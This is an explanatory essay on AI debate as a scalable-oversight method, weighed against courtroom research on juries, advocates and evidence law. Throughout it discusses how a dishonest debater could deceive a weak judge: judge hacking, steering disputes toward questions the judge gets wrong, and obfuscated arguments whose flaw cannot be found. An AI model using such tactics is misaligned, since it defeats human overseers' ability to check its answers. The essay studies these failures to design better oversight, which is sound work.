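# Do judges resist skilled wrong arguments? Courtroom evidence and AI debate

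## What AI debate assumes about its judge, and how courts can test it

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, chooses between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed it as a training method. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so over many rounds each learns to argue in whatever way wins. The systems therefore learn to tell the truth if judges tend to side with it, but learn smooth talk if that is what tends to win judges over.

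Common-law courts in England, the United States and much of the former British Empire have held similar contests for centuries. Opposing professionals argue before people who usually know less about the matter than they do, and psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied what those people decide. Irving and colleagues called human adversarial debate a useful analogy. They pointed to experts who explain technical matters to juries with no background in them, and wrote that knowing when legal arguments lead to the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

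### The game and its baseline

In a debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In the 2018 example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or flight times, and does not need to if both debaters are strong, because each has already picked the line of argument most likely to win. That one line then represents all the arguments they could have made.

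The same method lets a judge with limited abilities settle a very large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those two figures is false too. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one system's answer can settle a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller. The debate result also requires the judge to make no mistakes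 on the small question that ends each debate.

People are less reliable than a test for primes, so the proposal rests on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". According to the proposal, only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Eight years later, the question is still open. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) says that truthful arguments must have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and names human cognitive bias as an important reason to doubt that they will.

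Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly a wrong one, and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, with people playing the experts in the main experiment. In a debate, two people who could read the story argued for the right and the wrong answer, quoting short passages to a judge who could not read it. In a consultancy, one person argued alone, for the wrong answer half the time, with twice the room for argument and quotation. The researchers meant this as a worst case of common chatbot training, in which people rate answers and the system learns to earn high ratings. Raters who cannot tell true from false will reward whatever sounds true. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues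 (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledged that consultancy is easy for any rival method to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. They would see stronger evidence for debate if judges did clearly better with a debate than unaided.

Debate matters for weak judges, who have less knowledge or ability than the debaters on a question and cannot work out the answer alone. Experimenters have made judges weak in two ways. One is information asymmetry, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, such as the hidden stories. The other is a gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues had smaller language models judge larger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, because people supervising very capable AI will lack skill as well as facts. A juror in a trial that depends on a mixed DNA sample is weak in both ways, since the juror was not at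 the scene and cannot do the chemistry.

A weak judge might do more damage than lowering the score. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pictured debate as an amplifier. Debates could end up unbiased if a biased judge gives way once someone points out the bias, but they could get worse if the judge accepts whatever confirms it, because the best strategy is then to appeal to the bias. Debate would therefore work with judges above some threshold of ability and backfire with those below it. Irving and Askell offered this threshold as an intuition, and nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary person is above or below it.

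### Five premises

The claim that lies are harder to sustain than to refute combines several assumptions. A judge could satisfy only some of them, so it helps to consider each one separately.

1. Evidence outweighs presentation. Where one side has the better evidence and the other the better delivery, the judge goes with the evidence. This does not require judges to be deaf to delivery, only that delivery should count for less.

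2. Added skill helps the true side at least as much as the false one. What matters here is the direction of change. A judge who is right four times in five against today's debaters may do worse against better ones if every gain in ingenuity is worth more to the liar. Michael and colleagues found some early support, with accuracy rising with the debaters' skill in debate and falling with the consultant's skill in consultancy, though their skilled group was human and their unskilled group was GPT-4, so more than skill differed.

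3. The cues judges rely on track truth. A weak judge cannot check everything and falls back on signs such as confidence, credentials, fluency or agreement with what the judge already thinks. Irving and colleagues worried most about the last of these, which psychologists call belief bias: people rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. A cue can also be informative by accident. In the reading-comprehension debates, the person defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, and the researchers held back each speech until both were in so that judges could not use the delay. A debater who knew about the cue could have faked it just as easily.

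4. The opponent's reply repairs what the judge misses. This takes three things: the opponent has to find the flaw, explain it, and have the judge see that it is one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, stressed the last. Where it works, the gain over consultancy is easy to understand. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, observed that a judge facing a lone consultant who shows no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An opponent who has read the same text can produce it.

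5. A debater cannot seek out the errors that remain. Every judge makes some mistakes, and what matters is whether a debater can find them and aim for them. Winning by exploiting a judge's regular errors, instead of by being right, is judge hacking.

The last of the five is the least familiar from ordinary argument and probably the most dangerous. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would have to make to show that debate training had produced a safe system. One step is that the human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. They reasoned that random mistakes should cancel out over the course of training, because they push the debaters in no particular direction, but that systematic mistakes do not, because they reward the same dishonest move again and again. They expected good human judgment to be among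 the hardest parts of the case to secure.

A judge with a low error rate on ordinary questions may still be unreliable in a debate. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguished the questions that people ordinarily meet from those that trained debaters end up putting to them. A judge who errs on one ordinary question in a hundred will be wrong every time if the debaters can steer every dispute to the kind of question the judge gets wrong. The first debate experiment showed a small version of this problem. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% on six random pixels to 88.9%. But the lying program, instructed only to win, still found the classifier's weak spots. Its successful lies clustered on 8 and 9,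 whereas the errors on random pixels had been scattered fairly widely across the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

### The parts of a trial

In a common-law trial, each side has an advocate, a lawyer who presents its case and attacks the other side's. Witnesses report what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses give opinions based on special training, for example about a fingerprint or the cause of a death. After the side that called a witness has questioned them, the opposing advocate does so too, which is called cross-examination. The fact-finder, either a jury or a trial judge sitting alone, decides what happened. When there is a jury, the trial judge still rules on the law and decides which evidence the jury may hear.

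The fact-finder in court corresponds to the judge in an AI debate, and the advocate corresponds roughly to the debater. The match is only rough because an AI debater has both the will to win and specialist knowledge, which in court mostly belong to different people, the lawyer and the expert. The expert also owes the court an honest opinion, at least in principle. Research on lawyers therefore bears on how skill and motive affect a decision, and research on experts bears on what happens when the listener cannot follow the subject, but neither covers an advocate who is also the expert.

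In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman gave a reason for preferring the courtroom to models such as peer review. A listener had objected that science reaches truth by letting people defend what they believe. Bowman replied that this works because we can trust a colleague who claims to believe something, and that we shouldn't assume we can trust a language model in the same way. The situation with an AI is closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

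### Persuadable, sensitive or sceptical

Studies of judges and juries often report that some feature of a trial "made a difference" to the verdict. Such a result can have three different explanations, with very different implications for debate. Suppose a judge hears 100 sound claims and 100 flawed ones, and accepts 80 of the sound ones and 60 of the flawed ones. The judge has correctly accepted 80 claims and correctly rejected 40, for an accuracy of 60%. Suppose the court then adds one of two safeguards, perhaps a warning or a hostile questioner.

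| | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Safeguard A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| Safeguard B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% |

Safeguard A produces sensitivity, meaning the judge tells sound claims from flawed ones and believes only the flawed ones less. Safeguard B produces scepticism, meaning the judge believes all claims of that kind less, whether sound or flawed. When there are equal numbers of sound and flawed claims, accuracy depends only on the gap between the rates at which the judge accepts each. If *s* is the acceptance rate for sound claims and *f* is the rate for flawed ones, the share of correct judgments is ½ + (*s* − *f*)/2. Safeguard A widens the gap from 20 points to 50, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. Safeguard B leaves the gap at 20 points, so accuracy stays at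 60%.

If an experiment shows its volunteers only flawed claims, the two safeguards will look equally successful, because acceptance of those claims drops from 60 to 30 under either one. Researchers can see the difference only if they also test the safeguards on sound claims.

Persuadability is how much a judge's decisions change with who argues a side when the merits stay the same. Suppose a more gifted speaker presents the 200 claims, with no safeguard, and the judge now accepts 90 of the sound ones and 70 of the flawed. Delivery alone has raised acceptance by ten percentage points, but accuracy is still 60%, so a persuadable judge is not necessarily a worse one. Persuadability becomes a problem when the gifted speaker argues only one side, or when skill helps flawed claims more than sound ones. The second premise rules out the latter. Liu and colleagues measured persuadability in AI debates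 about detective stories and found that rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was true or false.

Scepticism is useful when most claims are flawed. If four in five were, safeguard B would raise the share of correct judgments from 48% to 66%, since rejection would usually be the right response. Scepticism helps much less in a two-answer debate, where the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, because a judge who discounts both debaters equally ends up with the ranking they started with. Debate needs a safeguard that improves sensitivity, which AI judges show in some settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on the three of five model pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than in consultancy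 while rejecting right answers about as often.

### Where the comparison is weak

Lawyers argue for whoever they represent, whereas the 2018 design lets each debater choose its answer, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues drew this contrast with legal argument themselves, noting that nobody in their game has to lie or is rewarded for defending an answer that somebody else picked because it was false. But their own image experiment fixed one player as honest and the other as the liar. Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random, and so does the training scheme that Bowman described. Kenton and colleagues tested assigned sides and also an "open" version, in which one debater argues for the answer it would itself have given and the other has to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues moved further from assigned sides by letting the critic agree. Much of the experimental work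 therefore tests something quite like a trial, and the courtroom evidence applies better to that work than to the original proposal.

Assigning a speaker a side does not determine what the speaker believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater with the wrong answer may sincerely think it right, and may then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. A lawyer can likewise sincerely believe that a guilty client is innocent. If lies are hard to sustain partly because liars know they are lying, that difficulty does not protect the judge from a debater who is honestly mistaken.

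A harder problem is that the truth of a real case is seldom known. A murder trial has no answer key like the one for a reading comprehension test, and its verdict can't serve as one because the verdict is what is being tested. Most records from real courts can therefore show that decisions changed, but not whether they got closer to the facts.

AI debaters also get far more feedback in training than trial lawyers ever do. A lawyer argues before a given jury once, learns the verdict, and often never finds out the reasons for it. A debater in training can argue before the same judge, or a model of that judge, thousands of times. In Bowman's scheme, its reward follows the judge's stated confidence, so a judge who is 75% sure of answer A gives A's debater a small gain and B's a small loss. Evidence that jurors resist skilled wrong arguments would therefore be weak support for the fifth premise,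 because nobody has searched those jurors for errors so thoroughly. It would be more worrying to find that jurors fall for such arguments, since a debater could presumably find the same weakness and exploit it more often.

Other differences may favor the judges in AI debate. Jurors are amateurs who serve briefly and aren't graded on accuracy, whereas Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate so that they could improve. Bowman imagined a small, heavily trained group of judges, and suspected that a careful person who is fooled often enough by the same fallacy will eventually learn to catch it. He conceded that the method fails if judges have blind spots that no amount of correction removes. Opposing lawyers can also differ enormously in ability, time and money, while AI debaters can be copies of one model and so evenly matched. Irving and colleagues thought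 an even match was necessary, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute.

Judges in the two settings also follow different rules. In the 2018 game, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, even if several others hold up. A jury weighs the case as a whole and may convict even if one witness has been discredited. The game needs its stricter rule so that a single line of argument can represent the entire tree of arguments. But Irving and colleagues admitted that people may find this rule unintuitive and hold on to an emotionally convincing point after an accompanying one turns out to be misleading.

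Finally, trials have goals besides accuracy. The Alignment Forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* points out that the United States Federal Rules of Evidence list two, "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". The post treats the rules as the product of long experience with misleading arguments. A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why one should think the rules had evolved towards truth rather than the legal system's other purposes. The doubt is fair, because courts protect a client's confidences to a lawyer even when those confidences would settle the case, and criminal courts demand a high standard of proof because they would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one. Acquitting a guilty person can therefore be consistent with how courts are designed to work, whereas the same verdict in a debate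 would be an error.

### Three kinds of court study

In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch a simulated case and give a verdict, and the researcher varies one feature between groups. Of the three main designs, only this one can cleanly separate sensitivity from scepticism, because the researcher writes the evidence and knows which of it is flawed. This takes at least four groups, since sound and flawed evidence must each be tested with and without the safeguard. The method suits the first, third and fourth premises because the researcher can hold the facts constant and change only the speaker's confidence, or add and remove a reply. Its weakness is a lack of realism. A volunteer with a twenty-page summary and no defendant in the room may focus on different things than a juror does after two weeks of testimony, and many experiments leave out deliberation.

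Random-assignment studies use real cases. Some courts assign defence lawyers or trial judges by rota or by lot, so over many cases each lawyer receives about the same mix of strong and weak ones. If one lawyer's clients go to prison less often, the lawyer is the likely reason. These studies come close to measuring persuadability with real stakes, but lawyers also investigate, negotiate and advise clients to plead guilty, so a difference in results may not come from anything said to a fact-finder. The studies also don't establish which defendants were guilty. Suppose one lawyer's clients are convicted in 50% of cases and another's in 60%. The better lawyer could have prevented the conviction of innocent people or of guilty ones, and these two explanations have opposite implications for the second premise.

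In exoneration studies, researchers collect convictions that later evidence, such as a DNA test, has shown to be wrong, and review the trials to see what persuaded the fact-finder. These studies are unusual in having both a real jury and a known error. But the sample is unrepresentative, because nearly all the cases are convictions (hardly anyone reinvestigates an acquittal), and they come from crimes that leave testable traces and prisoners who found someone to take up their case. The studies also lack a comparison group. Finding that 70 of 100 exonerated people had faced a confident eyewitness would not by itself link such witnesses to wrongful convictions, because 70 of every 100 rightly convicted people might have faced one too, and the studies don't include them.

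## When opposing advocates should lead a judge to the truth

Since the 1980s, economists have modeled a person with no special knowledge who listens to two rivals, each trying to win. In some of these models the listener reaches the right decision, but only under stated conditions. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about debates between machines, which hold under their own conditions. Both kinds of theory are mainly relevant to whether an opponent's reply makes up for what the judge misses, and whether a debater can seek out the errors that remain.

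### Parties who can hide facts but not fake them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts, but the decision maker can check anything they disclose.

Even a single self-interested party can end up revealing everything it knows. For example, a builder may know which of ten welds passed inspection and want the buyer to think well of them. If all ten passed, he will show all ten reports, so a buyer who sees only nine can infer that the tenth weld failed, and a buyer who sees none can infer that they all failed. Hiding reports therefore gains the builder nothing. This works only if the buyer knows what information the builder has and assumes that anything he withholds is unfavorable.

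Now suppose the buyer is naive and believes whatever reports he is shown. A rival builder who has seen the same inspection will reveal the failures. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can make up for a decision maker's naivety in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, so that whenever the decision is about to go wrong, someone who can prove it also wants to. The parties don't need equal resources, because showing a report costs nothing. Debates about a hidden story come fairly close to these conditions, since both debaters have the text and the judge can trust a quoted passage, though not necessarily the debaters' claims about what it means.

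Evidence usually costs money to produce, and juries bring prejudices with them. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models both conditions. Its jury starts out favoring one side and also treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has selected what to show. In this model, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

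A simplified version of their set-up shows why. A customer sues the maker of a protective coating, and the jury has to estimate how often the coating fails. The true failure rate is 60%. Each test costs the side that runs it $1, and damages rise from $0 if the jury estimates 0% to $125 if it estimates 100%. The customer reports only failures and the maker reports only passes. The jury estimates the failure rate by dividing the number of reported failures by the total number of reported results.

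On average the customer needs 1/0.6 tests to find a failure, at a cost of $1.67. The maker needs 1/0.4 tests to find a pass, which costs $2.50. If the jury has heard of *F* failures and *P* passes, one more failure raises its estimate by about *P*/(*F* + *P*)², and one more pass lowers it by about *F*/(*F* + *P*)². Each side goes on testing until another result is worth only what it costs:

125 × *P*/(*F* + *P*)² = 1.67  and  125 × *F*/(*F* + *P*)² = 2.50

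Dividing the second equation by the first gives *F*/*P* = 1.5. The customer reports 18 failures, the maker reports 12 passes, and the jury's estimate is 18/30, or 60%. Each side has run 30 tests and withheld the results that hurt it. The jury still reaches the truth, without any clever reasoning, because the side with more favourable evidence needs fewer tests to find each piece of it.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

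| Change to the set-up | Jury's estimate (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Jury starts as if it had already heard of 8 passes | 60% |
| Jury starts as if it had already heard of 16 passes | 54% |
| Maker's tests cost half as much | 43% |
| Maker can fake a pass for $1 | 38% |
| Jury counts every pass twice | 43% |

A moderate prejudice in the maker's favor does no harm. The maker relies on it and reports only 4 passes instead of 12, so the jury reaches the same totals as before. With a strong prejudice, the maker stops testing, which breaks Froeb and Kobayashi's condition, and some of the bias remains. The wrong side also gets ahead if its tests are cheaper or it fakes results. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, consider parties who can falsify evidence at a cost. That assumption seems more natural for AI debaters, since inventing a plausible argument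 takes them very little effort.

The last row matters most for judge hacking. Competition corrects a jury's mistaken initial belief, but not a consistent tendency to misread a type of evidence. The maker has an incentive to supply more of whatever evidence the jury overvalues, and the customer cannot cheaply offset this. A model that assumes a naive but otherwise accurate jury therefore does not support the fifth premise.

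### One investigator or two advocates

Many courts in continental Europe use an inquisitorial procedure, in which the court does most of the investigating itself. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes a trial judge who reads a file on the case in advance, lets each witness tell the story in their own words, and then asks questions. The parties' lawyers add a few at the end. In an adversarial procedure, the fact-finder instead hears two one-sided accounts. The AI counterpart of the inquisitorial procedure would be one system told to look into both answers and report fairly, which is a different baseline from consultancy.

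Part of the economic case for opposing advocates is that they have more incentive to look for evidence than a single investigator does. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a principal who cannot see how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the resulting decision. Suppose an investigator finds good evidence for one side. If the same person then finds good evidence for the other, the two cancel out, and the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. The investigator therefore has no incentive to make the second search. Two advocates, each paid for one side's success, do not face this conflict. The argument assumes that advocates can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and that the decision maker responds sensibly to the evidence presented.

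In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) found a different advantage of hearing opposing parties, which is that the arbitrator can place the burden of proof well. For this reason, the adversarial procedure was strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even though Shin assumed that an investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

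For example, Ann and Ben both claim a painting, and each is equally likely to own it. Ann could prove her ownership 80% of the time if she were the owner, but Ben could prove his only 40% of the time. An investigator would find proof 60% of the time whoever the owner is, guess otherwise, and so be wrong in 20% of cases. An arbitrator who hears both claimants and sees no proof can reason that Ann would probably have had some if she owned the painting, and award it to Ben. That is a mistake only if Ann owns it and has no proof, which happens in 10% of cases. The improvement comes entirely from the difference between 80% and 40%. If each claimant could prove ownership 60% of the time, the arbitrator would also be wrong in 20% of cases. Two copies of the same AI model would be about equally well informed, so a judge could learn little from which of them failed to produce proof. *Some Experimental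 Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested Shin's idea in the laboratory, examining whether the two procedures differ predictably when the decisive facts stay hidden.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares parties who know more than the court, but each show only their most extreme evidence, with a neutral investigator who takes a simple average of a sample. It finds that neither procedure is better in general. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that advocates reach any given standard of justice at a lower social cost, but that private wealth limits what each side can investigate, so the inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable. AI debaters can have equal computing budgets, but this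 helps little if one side's task is far harder than the other's, as the theory of obfuscated arguments will show.

### Laboratory comparisons

Psychologists at the University of North Carolina began testing the adversary system in the early 1970s. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a stabbing case where the issue was self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds, with each further fact costing more, and then chose which ones to pass on to the court. Half were told to advance a client's interests and that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The others were told to help the trial judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found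 were favourable.

Advocates searched harder than students serving the court only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, advocates bought 24.5 to 27.5 facts on average, compared with 19.0 to 21.5 for the students serving the court. At 50% and 75% there was no significant difference. Advocates also slanted their selection of facts far more. On an index where 0 means passing on a faithful sample and 1 means maximum slant, advocates averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and the students serving the court between 0.01 and 0.15.

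In the coating example, the jury got the right answer because both sides searched equally hard. In this experiment, an advocate with a weak case who faced another advocate bought 27.5 facts, while one with a strong case bought 17.0. If each had passed on only the facts that helped their side, the court would have heard about 7 for the weak side and 13 for the strong side. The weak side, with 25% of the facts in its favour, would have supplied 35% of the evidence. This calculation ignores facts that both sides found. The extra searching helps a fact-finder who wants as much information as possible, but it biases one who trusts the balance of evidence presented towards the weaker case. The same could happen in a debate, since the debater with the false answer has more reason to search widely for something that sounds good. The groups were small, with eight to ten students in each condition,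 and the experiment measured what a court would have heard, not what it would have decided.

Damaska was responding to an earlier study by the same researchers on whether adversary presentation counters bias in the person who decides. He thought laboratory trials were the right way to study the question, since real verdicts are hard to score for accuracy. But he warned that the style of presentation at trial matters much less than who controls the issues and who gathers the evidence. An experiment that uses the same prepared facts for both procedures therefore leaves out much of the difference between them, though having participants buy facts restores some of it.

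Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested what happens when listeners cannot check what they are told. Volunteers acting as listeners answered two-choice mathematics problems from a college entrance test. They had 60 seconds for each problem, and gained 50 cents for a right answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two other volunteers saw the correct answer and each announced "a" or "b". One of these speakers profited when the listeners answered correctly, and the other when they answered incorrectly. The listeners knew this, but not which speaker was which.

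In theory, the listeners should have ignored both announcements, but they did better than a control group working alone. The expert with a reason to lie sometimes told the truth anyway, and listeners sensibly trusted an answer when both experts gave it. This is poor support for AI debate, because a debater trained to win would not tell the truth when lying helps it win, and two debaters assigned opposite answers never agree. In another condition, closer to a debate, the experts exchanged reasons and always contradicted each other, so listeners could not rely on agreement. They improved even more than when the experts gave bare answers, and Boudreau and McCubbins credit the reasons alone. However, the liars were volunteers chosen at random and replaced often, so they had no chance to learn which false reasons work. The result supports the value of an opponent's reply against amateurs, but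 it gives little evidence about how much added skill would help the false side.

### Debates in which each argument reveals one fact

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes much the same set-up for AI. In its "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals the true value of one of them. Debaters do not lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check. The judge updates correctly on each revelation but, like Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, ignores that a debater selected it. Each debater speaks *N* times.

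If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, debate leads to the truth because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey built questions that show how this happens, and a row of switches is the easiest way to picture them.

If the question is whether all the switches are on, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal every one, while the liar only has to avoid helping. If the question is whether an even number of switches are on, each revelation leaves the judge no wiser until the last switch is known. If the judge also expects nearly all the remaining switches to be off, each one revealed to be on swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last wins. A liar can also stall by raising an obscure problem that sounds fatal but has an equally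 obscure solution. The honest debater must spend a turn explaining each part of the solution, and the judge may lose patience before then.

They were more optimistic about questions where each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given the answer. The weights then add up, and both debaters do best by presenting their strongest evidence first. The remaining danger is that the debate ends before all the evidence has been presented. Suppose the truth has 40 pieces of evidence worth 1 point each and the falsehood has 5 worth 3 points each. After five turns each, the falsehood leads by 15 to 5. The truth pulls ahead only after the fifteenth turn, and would eventually win by 40 to 15. A short debate therefore favours a false answer with a few strong points over a true one that rests on many small ones.

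The model also gives researchers a test they could run on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is where they would want to use debate. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The original theorem about debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether a real honest debater could carry out the winning strategy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules that make this possible. One debater writes out its full reasoning, the other points to a single step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest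 version, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, so raters could supervise the drafting of a very long contract by reading a few of its sentences.

People disagree about many such steps, and the 2024 paper covers these too. In its example, an AI reviewing the research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study because, it claims, three in four people would see a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins the dispute if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version needs a conclusion that is robust to small errors in the individual judgments, and it takes more human effort when the conclusion is less robust.

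Both versions require a complete argument that people could have checked, given enough time. In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, the debaters skip most of that argument. This creates the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in debate experiments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot find the mistake, despite being sure there is one.

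Suppose two debaters argue about whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime, but the dishonest one claims that it is. This debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To win, the honest debater must pick a range that does, which requires factoring the number, and no known method does that efficiently. If each round splits the claim into five parts and the debate lasts ten rounds, picking at random would reach a single hidden flaw about once in ten million debates. The honest debater's reply fails because they cannot find the flaw, even if the judge is unbiased and attentive.

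In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's task. The debater making the case, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it into further subclaims. It earns a reward when the estimator's probabilities at one level are inconsistent with those at the next and the prover predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities as the standard for comparison.

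Suppose a false argument has 20 steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every step a 95% chance of being right. Because the prover can't identify the bad step, it will probably choose a sound one, where the estimate is only five percentage points too low, and gain almost nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, as long as the prover can't exploit its uncertainty.

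An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only limited errors in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those favourable studies must be flawed to overturn the claim that most studies do, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a 20-step proof that any single false step ruins, ρ is 20, and a 1% chance of error in each step can mean a 20% chance of error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments, like empirical science, to be stable, because both combine many uncertain pieces of evidence.

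The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. It rejects unstable true arguments along with the false ones they resemble. An honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average over many questions, but this does not guarantee that the judge will be right about a particular one.

In practice, the prover must split its argument into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. The first version of the main theorem was wrong, and three of the six authors corrected it by redefining stability.

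### When the debaters choose the questions

Like the original theorem, the later ones assume that the judge's answer to the final small question is correct, or at least an accurate sample of human opinion. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate listed as an open problem the case where judges are wrong about some subset of questions.

A judge's low error rate on ordinary questions gives no protection against a debater who can always steer the dispute to a question the judge gets wrong, and even occasional steering raises the error rate substantially. Suppose a judge errs on 2% of ordinary questions, and each debate comes down to one question. If a dishonest debater can steer one debate in ten to a question the judge gets wrong, the error rate rises to about 12%, and if the debater can do so in half of debates, it rises to 51%.

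It may not be difficult for a liar to steer the argument to a question the judge gets wrong. If an argument could end at any of 100 questions, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of being wrong on each, there is an 87% chance that the judge would be wrong on at least one. In the original game, the honest opponent chooses which part of a claim to dispute, so the liar does not fully control where the argument ends. But the liar decides how to split the claim, and can try to make every route end at a question on which the judge is unreliable. Adding jurors helps only to the extent that they make mistakes on different questions.

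Irving, who distinguished ordinary questions from debater-chosen ones, has proposed a protocol that would tolerate a fixed share of errors. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that picks out up to a set share of questions, written ε, and he may replace the judge's answer to any of them. If ε is 2% and the judge is wrong on no more than 2% of questions, an honest Bob can correct all the mistakes, but a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to replace good answers with bad ones. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still works whichever 2% of the judge's answers Bob replaces, so her case can't depend on one narrow type of question.

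Bob could not write out such a rule for every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately, resetting it every time so that its answers cannot shift to suit the argument. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it rejects too many of them.

It is hard to decide what the 2% should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people ordinarily meet, it may include every question that trained debaters ever reach, and Bob could then block even a true case. One reader of the proposal made a similar point about specialised questions. The questions that bear on whether a particular computer program will ever stop running are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could corrupt all of them and stay within the 2%. The same would be true of the questions that bear on one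 defendant's guilt.

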